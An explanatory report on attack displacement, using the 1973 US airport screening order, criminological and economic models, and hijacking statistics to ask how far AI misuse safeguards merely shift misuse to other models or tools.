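# Attack displacement in counterterrorism and its lessons for AI misuse safeguards

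## What does it mean to displace an attack?

Attack displacement is a rise in other attacks caused by hardening one target or method of attack. Hardening means making that target or method harder, riskier or more expensive for attackers to use. The standard example is US airport screening. From 5 January 1973, US airlines had to inspect every carry-on bag and screen every passenger with a metal detector before boarding. At airports that did not yet have a detector, passengers had to agree to a search before they could board.

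Davis (1973), then an assistant secretary at the US Department of Transportation, gave the official reasons for the order in *The Government's Response to Hijacking*. Hijackers made 40 attempts in the United States in 1969 and succeeded in 33. A voluntary deterrence programme started that October, and by 1972 the success rate had dropped to 32 per cent. But Davis still counted 27 attempts in 1970, 27 in 1971 and 31 in 1972. In the autumn of 1972, two armed groups took airliners to Cuba within twelve days of each other. One group killed an airline employee in Houston, and the other shot a copilot and collected about $2 million in ransom. The Federal Aviation Administration issued its emergency order on 5 December.

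Davis divided the earlier hijackers into those who wanted passage to a sanctuary, usually Cuba, and those who wanted a large sum of money quickly. A checkpoint does not remove either motive, so someone who wanted money could kidnap a banker instead, and someone bound for Cuba could look for a boat. Either could also give up. Hijacking figures alone therefore cannot show whether would-be hijackers stopped after the order or did something else.

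The events of the next few years do not settle it. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Aviation Security*, nobody hijacked a scheduled airliner in the United States again until September 1976. But a bomb on a US airliner bound from Tel Aviv to New York killed 88 people in September 1974, and a bomb in a locker at LaGuardia Airport killed 11 in December 1975. Perhaps some of these bombers would otherwise have hijacked a plane, though bombers had attacked US airliners since 1955, long before anyone screened passengers.

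### The forms of displacement

Substitution is the attacker's choice to replace a blocked option with another, and it depends on what the alternatives require and offer. Displacement is the observed result of that choice. Criminologists, who developed most of the vocabulary, classify displacement by what the offender changes. The hijacking examples in this table are invented.

| What changes | A would-be hijacker | An ordinary offender |
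|---|---|---|
| Place | Boards at a foreign airport that does not screen | Burgles the next neighbourhood |
| Time | Waits for a day when the checkpoint has no staff | Burgles by day instead of by night |
| Target | Seizes a train instead of an aircraft | Robs younger people when older ones are out of reach |
| Method | Threatens the crew with a fake bomb instead of a gun | Enters by the front door after gates close the back alley |
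| Type of offence | Kidnaps an executive for the ransom | Gives up forging cheques for credit-card fraud |
| Offender | A second group takes over after police arrest the first | A new drug dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner |

Research on terrorism usually draws these lines more loosely and treats hijacking, bombing, kidnapping and assassination as alternative methods of attack.

Criminologists disagree about whether the last row, new offenders, counts as displacement. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, includes it as a sixth form. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, calls it replacement and uses "displacement" only for changes the same offenders make. The disagreement matters more for arrests than for hardening, because a metal detector also obstructs newcomers.

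Researchers also disagree about how long, and for whom, a later crime still counts as displaced. Barnes describes a study that counted a burglar as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day as the one he had to abandon. At the other extreme, a definition could include Barnes's imagined young robbers, who hold up convenience stores because alarms made bank burglary impractical years earlier, before they thought of trying it. Displacement is almost bound to be rare under the narrow definition and is nearly inevitable under the broad one. Most studies of terrorism avoid the problem by counting attacks instead of following attackers, so they can show whether other attacks rose but not whether the same people carried them out.

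### When other attacks fall too

Hardening can also reduce attacks it does not directly prevent. Clarke and Weisburd named this effect in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* and described it as the reverse of displacement. Their clearest example is a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England. The operator put working cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The children responsible knew that cameras had caught some of them, but they did not know which buses had cameras.

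Clarke and Weisburd use the term "deterrence" for that mechanism, in which offenders overestimate the risk of arrest. They also describe discouragement, in which the effort no longer seems worth the reward. On a British housing estate, burglars had been breaking into homes to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. Replacing the meters in homes that had already been burgled reduced the risk of burglary across the whole estate, apparently because burglars could no longer count on finding cash in a given home.

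Attack methods can also be complements, which rise and fall together, so defending against one also reduces the other. Enders and Sandler (1993) found both patterns in quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. In their estimates, metal detectors reduced both hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, while kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages increased.

Clarke and Weisburd distinguish complements from diffusion. In their example, a campaign against prostitution in a North London red-light district was followed by a fall in burglary and car theft, probably because the people who committed those crimes no longer had a reason to come. They consider this a side effect with an obvious cause, whereas diffusion is unexpected. It is rarely possible to tell the two apart from a table of incidents alone, so this report uses "diffusion of benefits" for any fall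 in attacks on targets, or by methods, that the measure did not cover.

### The displacement ratio

The displacement ratio is the number of attacks added elsewhere divided by the number prevented at the hardened point. Take an invented country with 30 hijackings and 50 other attacks a year. New checkpoints cut hijackings to 10, so they prevent 20. What the country gains depends on the other attacks:

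| Other attacks afterwards | Added elsewhere | Displacement ratio | Total attacks (80 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.5 | 70 |
| 75 | 25 | 1.25 | 85 |
| 46 | −4 | −0.2 | 56 |

With a ratio of 0 the country keeps the whole benefit, and with 0.5 it keeps half. The ratio can exceed 1 if the alternative is easier, for instance if attackers can carry out two small bombings with the effort that one elaborate hijacking took. The negative ratio in the bottom row is diffusion.

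With real data, an analyst also has to estimate what would have happened without the measure. Guerette gives the figures for a police project in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England. Crime fell from 207 offences to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the area around it, while a comparison area saw a rise from 308 to 318. Had the first two areas followed the comparison area's rise of about 3 per cent, they would have had roughly 214 and 184 offences. On that assumption the project prevented 104 offences in the neighbourhood, and the surrounding area had 27 fewer than expected. The displacement ratio is −27 divided by 104, or −0.26. Criminologists report the same quantity with the sign reversed, as the "weighted displacement quotient". (Guerette prints 0.411 for this case, but the counts give 0.26.)

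### Equal counts, unequal harm

The displacement ratio counts every attack equally, even though some kill many more people than others. The two hijackings that led to the 1972 order killed one person in total, while the bomb on the flight from Tel Aviv killed 88. If a checkpoint prevented twenty hijackings like those but led to one bombing like that, the ratio would be only 0.05, but far more people would die than without the checkpoint.

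A simple correction is to multiply the displacement ratio by the average harm of a displaced attack divided by the average harm of a prevented one. If the product is above 1, the measure has done more harm than good. With a displacement ratio of 0.5, this happens when displaced attacks are on average more than twice as harmful as prevented ones, and with a displacement ratio of 1, it happens when they are more harmful by any amount.

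The criminologists Robert Barr and Ken Pease introduced the terms "benign" and "malign" displacement in 1990. Displacement is benign when the new acts do less harm than the old ones would have done, as when a robber turns to petty theft, and malign when they do more, as when a burglar turns to armed robbery. Guerette adds that it also matters who suffers, so a project that moves crime away from children or elderly people may be worth having even if every offence reappears somewhere else. Some people will disagree, especially the new victims, and Guerette concedes that deliberately relocating crime raises ethical problems.

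Displacement is more likely to be benign when the new crime is unfamiliar to the offender. Barnes points out that a cheque forger who takes up credit-card fraud runs a higher risk of failure or arrest in the first few attempts. This benefit may not last, because offenders learn, and Barnes warns that a measure that forces only small adjustments could widen their range of skills.

Private and public interests in displacement also differ. Barnes remarks that even if metal detectors only moved terrorism from hijacking to other activities, millions of air travellers would be quite satisfied. An airline can reasonably judge its checkpoints by what happens on its aircraft, but a government also has to count attacks displaced to other places, such as railway stations.

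### Why displacement is hard to see

To measure displacement, researchers must first guess where the attacks would go, and they tend to look where the data are easiest to get. Guerette tabulates 572 checks for displacement, from 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime. Of the checks, 272 were for a move to another place, 49 for a change of method and only 31 for a change of time. An offender who moves into another police force's territory, or takes up an offence that victims seldom report, disappears from the figures. Displacement may also build up slowly, after the evaluation has ended.

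Even a correct guess about where attacks will move may not be enough to detect displacement. Pease, quoted by Clarke and Weisburd, imagined burglars who scatter into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, and concluded that "even total displacement would be undetectable". Suppose checkpoints prevent 20 hijackings a year and all 20 reappear as other attacks. If attacks occur independently, a yearly count varies by chance by about its square root, so a method that averages 50 attacks a year will often come out 7 higher or lower. If all 20 extra attacks use that one method, the count rises to about 70, and a careful analyst will probably notice. If they spread evenly over ten such methods, each count rises by 2, which nobody could tell from chance. Adding the ten counts together does not help much, because a total of 500 varies by about 22.

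Conversely, it is just as easy to mistake an unrelated rise in other attacks for displacement. Other attacks may rise after a new measure because of a war or a new militant group, for example.

Diffusion can also distort the comparison that an evaluation depends on. When the London Underground installed cameras in some stations, theft and robbery also fell in nearby stations without cameras. The evaluators treated the fall in the nearby stations as a coincidence that complicated their work. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that it may have been a benefit of the cameras. If so, comparing the two groups of stations would understate the cameras' effect.

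Barnes accordingly doubts that research can ever rule displacement out, and adds that successful projects are more likely to be evaluated and published. These are good reasons to distrust a flat claim that no displacement occurred, but they don't support the claim that displacement was complete, which is equally hard to demonstrate. A good study can put limits on how much displacement there was to the alternatives it examined.

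### The same question about AI

AI developers also harden their models with misuse safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering what users send and what the model returns, monitoring use, or banning accounts. A safeguard on one company's model makes that model harder to misuse but doesn't change the alternatives. A user who is refused help with a cyberattack can try another company's model, a stolen account, or an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The user can also go without AI and rely on manuals, search engines and accomplices.

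How much displacement matters depends on uplift, which is how much an AI model improves an attacker's chance or scale of success compared with a stated alternative. Suppose an attacker would succeed 10 per cent of the time without AI, 15 per cent with one model and 14 per cent with a rival model. The first model's uplift is five percentage points compared with no AI, but only one point compared with the rival.

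When a model refuses a request, its developer can see the request in its logs but usually cannot see what the user does next. Similarly, an airport that turns a passenger away does not learn where that passenger goes. How many would-be attackers give up after a refusal, how many find another way, and how much harm can those who find one still do?

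## Why would an attacker switch instead of giving up?

Economists approach this question with the theory they use for shoppers. Someone with a fixed budget buys less of a product when its price rises, and may buy more of something else. Walter Enders, one of the two economists who estimated how metal detectors affected other kinds of attack, says in Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do. If one kind of attack requires more resources than before, a rational group will switch to similar kinds. "Rational" means only that the group picks the best available option by its own standards, however vile.

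### A budget for attacks

Suppose a group has resources R (money, weapons and trained people, all counted in one unit) and divides them between two methods of attack. A successful attack costs p₁ by the first method and p₂ by the second, so x₁ attacks of one kind and x₂ of the other must satisfy

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ = R.

Hardening raises one of the costs. A checkpoint that foils half of all attempts, for example, doubles the cost of each success.

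Let R be 12 and both costs 1. If the group values the methods equally, it carries out 6 attacks of each kind. Now double the first cost. The result depends on how readily the group accepts one method in place of the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard version of the model,

x₁ ÷ x₂ = (p₂ ÷ p₁)^σ.

With an elasticity of 2, doubling the first cost cuts the ratio of first-method to second-method attacks to a quarter. The only combination that fits the budget is then 2 and 8, since 2 × 2 + 8 = 12. Other elasticities give other results:

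| Elasticity of substitution | Hardened method (6 before) | Other method (6 before) | Total (12 before) | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Perfect substitutes | 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 |

The substitution effect pushes the group towards the second method, which now takes fewer resources than the first. The resource effect (economists usually say "income effect") works against this by reducing attacks of both kinds. The group is in effect poorer, because its old plan of 6 and 6 would now take 18 and it has only 12.

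To separate the substitution effect from the resource effect, imagine that a sponsor raises the group's resources to 18 units, so that it can still afford its old plan. With an elasticity of 1, the group would carry out 4.5 attacks by the hardened method and 9 by the other, so the substitution effect adds 3 attacks by the other method. If the sponsor then takes back the extra 6 units, the 9 attacks fall to 6, and the two effects cancel exactly. With an elasticity of 2, the substitution effect adds 6 attacks by the other method and the resource effect removes 4. With an elasticity of 0.5, the substitution effect adds about 1.5 and the resource effect removes about 2.5, so the group uses both methods less.

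The other method can gain only the resources that the group stops spending on the hardened one. With an elasticity of 1, the group still spends 6 units on the hardened method but gets half as many attacks, so it frees nothing for the other method. With an elasticity of 0.5, it spends about 7 units on the hardened method and has to take the extra unit from the other one.

So rational choice alone is not enough to predict displacement, because a group can respond rationally to a checkpoint by carrying out fewer attacks of every kind. Predicting displacement also requires evidence about the elasticity.

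Some of that evidence comes from what the methods achieve. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) point out in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that hijackings and other hostage-takings can both bring ransom, freed prisoners and extensive news coverage, so it makes sense that a group would substitute one for the other. Enders goes further and describes the switch after 1973 as one for one, which would put the two methods in the bottom row of the table. Bombings and bomb hoaxes, by contrast, seem to be complements, presumably because a hoax frightens people more when real bombs have been going off.

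One method can also make another more effective. *A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) gives the example of the Tamil Tigers, who fought a conventional war in northern Sri Lanka while sending suicide bombers to the capital. The bombings forced the government to divert effort from the front. If better security in the capital had stopped the bombings, the war in the north would probably have become harder for the Tigers too. Across many conflicts, the paper finds little evidence that terrorism replaces civil war, and more evidence that rebels increasingly combine the two.

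Some theorists build displacement into their models without making this clear. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler present a model in which a group splits its resources between two countries, and better defences in one always shift some attacks to the other. This result depends on their assumption that each further success in a country is worth as much to the group as the last. Successes in the two countries are then perfect substitutes, and only diminishing returns to effort keep the group from moving all its attacks to the other country. The assumption is a reasonable simplification, but it means the model is not evidence that displacement happens.

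### When attackers give up

The group in the example spends all 12 units on attacks, so it cannot give up. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) includes that option by giving the attacker an opportunity cost, which is everything the attacker sacrifices or risks by attacking. This can include the resources used, possible retaliation, the loss of goodwill or aid, or the chance to attack someone else. The attacker multiplies each target's value by the chance of success, picks the target with the highest result, and attacks only if that result exceeds the opportunity cost.

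Suppose an attacker values an airport at 10 and a railway station at 6, with an 80 per cent chance of success at either, so their expected values are 8 and 4.8. A checkpoint then cuts the chance of success at the airport to 30 per cent, which lowers its expected value to 3. The attacker will switch to the station if not attacking is worth 4, but give up if it is worth 5. The choice now depends on whether the station is better than doing nothing, not on how much the attacker wanted the airport. Similarly, a user whom one AI model refuses has to decide whether the remaining options are worth the trouble.

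Criminologists tend to expect more offenders to give up than economists do, because they think an offence takes particular skills, tools and nerve, and usually a place the offender already knows. A teenager who steals from unlocked cars on the way home isn't set on committing a certain number of crimes. If the cars are locked, he may go home without ever thinking of trying a different offence. The burglars who had been emptying coin meters on a British housing estate seem to have behaved like this. In the economists' terms, such offenders have a low elasticity of substitution and an opportunity cost only slightly below the value of the crime, so a small obstacle is enough to make them give up.

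Both descriptions can be right, but about different attackers. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, describe terrorist groups as organisations that adjust their mix of attacks to survive and stay visible. A group that stops attacking may lose its recruits or its money, and it has staff whose job is to look for other ways to attack. A lone hijacker who wanted to get to Cuba had no organisation to keep alive and no such staff. It seems likely that organised groups switch more often than individuals acting on impulse, but this is a guess based on theory rather than data.

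Governments can also try to make peaceful activity more attractive, but Bandyopadhyay and Sandler explain why this may not reduce attacks. If a group can achieve its peaceful aims with fewer resources, it can spend what is left over on violence. Attacks fall only if this effect is smaller than the group's shift toward peaceful activity. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler know of only one empirical study of such policies, which concerns Israel.

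### The attacker's second choice

Even complete displacement usually leaves the attacker worse off. A group that hijacked aircraft before the checkpoint was introduced could have kidnapped people instead but chose not to, so it must have considered kidnapping no better than hijacking and probably worse. Economists call this inference revealed preference. The replacement attack is likely to cost more, fail more often or attract less attention. The group loses nothing by switching only if the two methods are equally good.

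A group's original choice of attack shows that it prefers that method to an alternative only if it knew about the alternative and could have used it. A group that only considers kidnapping after a checkpoint forces it to look for other methods might discover that it prefers kidnapping.

A more serious limit of revealed preference is that a method the attacker likes less may not be better for anyone else. Bier warns that hardening could push terrorists towards methods that are more difficult for them and bring less publicity, but kill more people. Something like this may have happened in the 1970s. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, the kidnappings that replaced hijackings caused more casualties than the hijackings had.

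How often this happens depends on how closely the attacker's aims match the victims' losses. If an attacker wants only to do as much damage as possible, both sides rank the targets in the same order, so a displaced attack should do less damage than the original would have. Some earlier models make this assumption about attackers, but Bier thinks it unrealistic because attackers also care about propaganda, cost and difficulty. She mentions the view that an attack on America must hit something people in the Middle East would recognise if it is to inspire al-Qaeda's supporters, which would make the Statue of Liberty a more tempting target than its economic value suggests. An attacker who finds the statue too well guarded might instead choose a less famous but more crowded place, where an attack could kill more people.

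### Choosing what to protect

If attackers respond to defences, a defender has to plan for the response. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) and Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson's *Choosing What to Protect* (2007) analyse this as a game in which the defender divides protection among several sites and the attacker then decides where to strike. In *Choosing What to Protect*, the attacker can see the defences, but the defender does not know which sites the attacker values most.

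An invented example shows the main result. A successful attack would kill 100 people at a stadium or 10 at a station, and an attack on either currently has a 50 per cent chance of success. The attacker is equally likely to be someone who values the stadium twice as much as the station or someone with the opposite preference. Each target is therefore equally likely to be attacked, and the expected death toll is 27.5, with 25 from the stadium and 2.5 from the station.

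Now someone offers free guards for the station, who would cut the chance of success there to 20 per cent. An attacker who prefers the station compares 2 × 0.2 for the station with 1 × 0.5 for the stadium, and goes to the stadium. Expected deaths rise to 50, so the defender should refuse the free guards. If the guards go to the stadium instead, both kinds of attacker choose the station, and expected deaths drop to 5.

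In this game, hardening one site makes attacks on the others more likely, and a good defender uses this effect. Bier and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes best to leave a site undefended. Money spent on an unimportant site is unavailable for important ones, and can also send attackers towards them. Bier applies this to US grants for terrorism preparedness, which guaranteed every state 0.75 per cent of the total regardless of its risk.

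The defender in the game also does better by announcing its defences than by hiding them, because a defence can't divert an attacker who doesn't know about it. Bier cautions against applying this to every defence. Air marshals, for instance, can't be divided among all flights, and it probably helps if hijackers don't know which flights have one.

Protecting individual targets works less well as the number of attractive targets grows. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but costs so much that only those over 100 storeys install it. If attackers move to buildings of 99 storeys, society has gained very little. When there are many similar targets, each is so unlikely to be attacked that protecting it costs more than it saves. Bier suggests that making attacks in general less worthwhile may achieve more than guarding individual places.

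### Who pays when attacks move

The owners of the tallest buildings would still want security technology even if it only diverted attackers to other buildings. Suppose two identical towers have different owners, and an attacker is certain to strike one of them and cause a $100 million loss. A security measure costs $20 million, and its only effect is to make the attacker prefer the other tower.

| | Other owner does not buy | Other owner buys |
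|---|---|---|
| Expected cost if I do not buy | $50 million | $100 million |
| Expected cost if I buy | $20 million | $70 million |

Each owner does better by buying, whatever the other does. Both therefore buy, and each faces an expected cost of $70 million instead of $50 million. Someone who owned both towers would buy nothing. Economists call the harm each owner does to the other a negative externality. Bier calls the outcome a "security race" and notes that it can happen without anyone wishing their neighbours harm. Owners only need to care less about their neighbours' losses than about their own.

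*The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) describes how the owners of Citigroup Center in New York were reinforcing the tower, apparently against terrorist attack. Because anyone could find out about the work, it probably made an attack on that building less likely. But if it also made an attack on the Chrysler Building or the Sears Tower more likely, society gained much less than Citigroup did.

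Bier thinks insurance might help. An insurer that covers many buildings pays for the loss whichever one is attacked, so it has little reason to reward measures that only move attacks from one to another.

Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, argues that governments threatened by the same network may each overspend on deflecting its attacks to other countries. This spending may not even protect their own citizens, because the attackers can strike those citizens abroad, where their government has little control over security. Enders and Sandler (1995), in *Terrorism*, showed that governments that share intelligence but still decide separately on deterrence can do worse than governments that do not coordinate at all.

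Against some threats, however, private defenders protect too little, as Keohane and Zeckhauser describe. If terrorists look for crowds, each company that moves out of a city centre makes the centre a slightly less attractive target. The people who stay benefit without having to move, so too few companies will leave. Airlines that transfer luggage to one another have a similar problem. An airline gains less from screening its own bags if a bomb can arrive from a competitor that does not screen, so all of them may choose not to screen. The argument that defenders overprotect applies where attackers choose among separate victims and can see who is protected.

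### Cutting the group's resources

Displacement depends on a difference in cost between methods, and reducing a group's resources, R, creates no such difference. In the worked example, cutting R from 12 to 9 lowers the number of each kind of attack from 6 to 4.5, which prevents 3 attacks in total whatever the elasticity of substitution. Doubling the cost of the first method also prevents 3 attacks if the elasticity is 1, but it prevents none if the methods are perfect substitutes.

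Enders's main argument to Bocchino, made on behalf of himself and Sandler, was that a democracy cannot guard everything, and a group that meets a strong defence looks for a weaker one. By contrast, freezing a group's assets, keeping weapons from it and reducing its numbers limit every kind of attack at once. Powell likewise distinguishes protecting single sites from spending on borders, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protects all sites if it succeeds.

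Keohane and Zeckhauser treat money, weapons, expertise, recruits and popular support as a group's "stock of terror capacity", and assume that expected damage grows faster than the stock. For example, al-Qaeda may have become substantially stronger between its 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa and the attacks of September 2001, but the destruction it caused increased far more. If that pattern is general, taking away a quarter of a group's capacity prevents more than a quarter of the expected damage.

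This shows that cutting a group's resources is useful, but it may be hard to do. We can't tell from the model whether removing a quarter of a group's resources is cheaper than doubling the cost of one method. Enders also claims that defensive policies "do little to thwart terrorism", but this holds only if the methods are close substitutes. Some attacks need hardly any resources, so financial sanctions are unlikely to stop them. Sandler cites an estimate that the bomb under the World Trade Center in 1993 cost $400 and did $550 million of damage.

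Groups can also replace the resources they lose. Gaibulloev and Sandler note that after governments moved against terrorist finance in 2001, groups soon found other sources of money, including ransoms. The financial measures may therefore have increased one kind of attack, kidnapping.

Force can provoke more violence, too. In April 1986 the United States retaliated for a bombing in West Berlin by bombing the Libyan leader's compound from British airbases. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that attacks on American and British interests jumped in the following three months and took about a year to return to their earlier average. They treat this kind of backlash as perhaps the biggest drawback of offensive measures in general, though retaliation is not quite the same as taking away a group's money or weapons.

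Finally, governments have more incentive to deflect attacks than to weaken the groups behind them. Weakening a shared enemy benefits every target, but the country that does it bears the whole burden, so each would rather leave the job to someone else. When a country hardens its own targets, it keeps the benefit and diverts some of the attacks to other countries. Gaibulloev and Sandler find that governments therefore rely too much on defences that deflect attacks and too little on measures against the groups themselves.

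## Did airport metal detectors reduce hijackings?

To estimate a displacement ratio for airport screening, we first need to know how many hijackings the screening prevented. Minor (1975), in *Skyjacking Crime Control Models*, gives yearly counts from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which include failed attempts:

| Year | All US aircraft | US scheduled airliners only | Aircraft of other countries |
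|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| 1969 | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| 1970 | 27 | 25 | 56 |
| 1971 | 27 | 25 | 31 |
| 1972 | 31 | 27 | 31 |
| 1973 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 1974 | 7 | 3 | 19 |

The only attempt to hijack a scheduled US airliner in 1973 took place on 2 January, three days before the screening order took effect. All three attempts in 1974 failed. One man used hostages to force his way onto an out-of-service aircraft. Another, Samuel Byck, killed an airport policeman and a copilot before killing himself. The third used a razor blade, a nail and an emergency axe, so he did not need to get a gun past the checkpoint.

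### Capture, prison and the hijacking fad

*An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (Landes, 1978) counted 124 US hijackings from 1968 to 1972, one in 1973 and ten in the next three years. Its totals differ slightly from Minor's, partly because it left out small private planes. To test whether the risk of punishment explained the pattern, the economist Landes used regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with several others. He estimated how the number of hijackings in each quarter changed with factors that included the probability that police caught a hijacker within a year, the probability that a captured hijacker went to prison, and the length of the sentence.

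About half the quarters had no hijackings and therefore no captures to count, so Landes filled the gaps with estimates from a second regression. As a check, he also analysed the number of days and the number of flights between hijackings. He found that higher chances of capture and imprisonment, and longer sentences, were associated with significantly fewer hijackings.

A rival explanation is that hijacking was a fad. Hijackers did copy each other. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom, and Landes counts seventeen imitators by the end of 1972. All of them failed, and three died. A change to the rear doors of the aircraft they used also made jumping much more dangerous. Landes thinks this kind of hijacking had already become too unrewarding to continue. Cuba was also becoming less appealing as news spread of how the Cubans treated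 hijackers. The share of hijackers trying to get there fell from 96 per cent in 1969 to 25 per cent in 1972.

Landes tested the fad explanation by adding the number of foreign hijackings to his regressions, on the assumption that a worldwide fad would also raise hijackings abroad. He estimated that there would have been 19 to 23 fewer US hijackings in 1968–72 if the fad had been half as strong, and 68 to 78 fewer if 80 per cent of hijackers had been caught instead of the actual 45 per cent.

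For the second test, he used the US capture and punishment figures to explain foreign hijackings. If those figures seemed to matter only because they happened to change as the fad faded, they should have appeared to explain foreign hijackings too. But two of the four deterrence measures had the wrong sign, and none was statistically significant.

This second test also provides some evidence about displacement. If tougher enforcement in the United States had sent hijackers to other countries, foreign hijackings should have risen with it, and Landes found no clear sign of that. His test could easily have missed a small shift, but Minor's counts make a large one unlikely. Between 1972 and 1973, hijackings of US aircraft fell by 29, while hijackings elsewhere fell by 11, from 31 to 20. If half of those 29 had moved abroad, the foreign total without them would have fallen from 31 to about 5.

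Minor suspected a shift towards helicopters and small charter planes, which mostly had no screening. His own figures offer little support for this. Hijackers attacked six US aircraft other than scheduled airliners in 1971–72 and five in 1973–74. He also thought it unlikely that thwarted hijackers took up other crimes, because psychological studies described most of them as impulsive and poorly prepared. But he conceded that hijackings were too rare for any such change to show up in figures for other violent crime.

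Minor also considered whether hijacking was a symptom of the social unrest of the late 1960s, but he found only four hijackings connected with the Vietnam War. Neither unrest nor a fad explains why hijackings dropped abruptly in the United States but only gradually elsewhere.

### How many hijackings did screening prevent?

Landes repeated his regressions using only data up to the end of 1972. He then used the results to forecast the number of hijackings from 1973 to the third quarter of 1976, supposing that there had been no compulsory screening and that the probability of capture had stayed at its 1972 level, which he put at 0.81. The forecast was for 41 to 60 hijackings on top of the 11 that happened. (His conclusion gives the range as 41 to 67, but his cost calculations use 60.)

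Landes's forecast implies 14 to 19 hijackings a year without the new measures, fewer than the 1968–72 average of 25 a year. Even against this lower baseline, the measures prevented about 80 to 85 per cent of the expected hijackings.

He attributes a little over half of this reduction to the checkpoint itself and the rest to the higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun. The two effects are hard to separate because screening probably also made capture on board more likely. A hijacker who has just walked through a metal detector will have trouble convincing the crew that he has a gun.

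### The time between attempts

In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) studied 826 hijackings and attempts worldwide up to 1985. They used a hazard model, which analyses the time until the next event. The hazard is roughly the chance that the next attempt comes today, given that none has come since the last one. The model estimates how much a policy changes the hazard after allowing for other influences, such as the year, the hijacker's purpose and the success of recent hijackings.

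The results are coefficients. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives a hazard ratio, the factor by which the policy multiplied the hazard. For flights from US airports, the coefficient for the measures of early 1973 was −1.598, which gives a hazard ratio of 0.20. On any given day, another attempt was therefore about 80 per cent less likely than it would have been without the measures. The last column shows the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors.

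| Hijackings | Cases | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From US airports | 265 | −1.598 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| From other airports | 556 | −0.653 | 0.52 | 0.35 to 0.78 |
| Non-terrorist | 700 | −0.996 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.53 |
| Terrorist | 123 | −0.644 | 0.53 | 0.24 to 1.17 |

The fall in hijackings from foreign airports gives a rough estimate of how far US hijackings would have fallen as the fad faded. If hijackings from US airports would have dropped to 52 per cent of their earlier rate anyway, as they did elsewhere, then the US measures account for the further fall from 52 to 20 per cent, a reduction of about 60 per cent. This is probably an underestimate, because foreign airports were gradually installing metal detectors too.

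Hijackers who still tried were also more likely to fail. Dugan and colleagues estimate that the chance of success fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for flights from US airports and from 0.90 to 0.43 for hijackings to Cuba. They use the FAA's definition, under which a hijacker succeeds by taking control of the plane, reaching the destination and avoiding immediate arrest or death.

A checkpoint that foils one hijacking may prevent others, because successful hijackings attract imitators. Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts came sooner after several successes close together. They did not find this pattern after clusters of attempts when they counted both successes and failures. They also cite a 1986 study in which Robert Holden estimated that each successful US hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts.

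The FAA counted only people who got past the security gate, so its figures don't distinguish would-be hijackers who stayed away from any whom guards stopped at the checkpoint. Only those who remained free could switch to another kind of attack.

In January 1972 the FAA ordered tighter screening on US flights only. In the model, the hazard then doubled for flights from US airports and fell by 40 per cent for flights from everywhere else. The order can hardly have caused both changes, so the hazard ratios must also reflect other events. The drop in 1973 is visible in the raw counts, but its size is less certain than the model's intervals suggest.

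### Terrorist hijackers

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies they studied had no impact on terrorist hijackings, but their evidence for this is weak. They estimate a hazard ratio of 0.53 for terrorists, a fall of almost half. This result narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. By their one-sided test, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 6 per cent of the time.

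The measures reduced the hazard by an estimated 47 per cent, but with only 123 terrorist cases, the reduction would have had to be about 49 per cent to be statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of three-quarters to a small increase.

A better question is whether terrorists responded less to the policies than other hijackers did. Dugan and colleagues compared the coefficients for the two groups and got a z-score of 0.78, so the gap was 0.78 times its standard error. Even if the policies had affected both groups equally, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 40 per cent of the time. Dugan and colleagues accept that this is only weak support for their hypothesis.

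The two groups also boarded at different airports. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States. In the model, the 1973 measures start everywhere in February of that year, although many foreign airports did not get metal detectors until later. The estimate for terrorists therefore mostly reflects airports that got them late, and it is almost identical to the 0.52 for all flights from foreign airports. Location alone could explain why terrorists seem to have responded less.

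Terrorists may still be harder to stop than other hijackers. *A Situational Model for Distinguishing Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Aerial Hijackings, 1948–2007* (Fahey, LaFree and colleagues, 2011) compared 122 terrorist hijackings with 897 others and found that signs of organisational resources distinguished the two groups. Such resources make a checkpoint easier to get around. Minor made a similar point about the terrorists who killed at least thirty people in a hijacking in Rome in December 1973.

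### What else changed in early 1973

Dugan and colleagues had to combine metal detectors and two other policies in one variable because all three began within six weeks of one another, so the hazard ratios describe their joint effect. US aircraft faced about one attempted hijacking every twelve days in 1972. At that rate, six weeks would have brought only three or four attempts, too few to separate the policies' effects.

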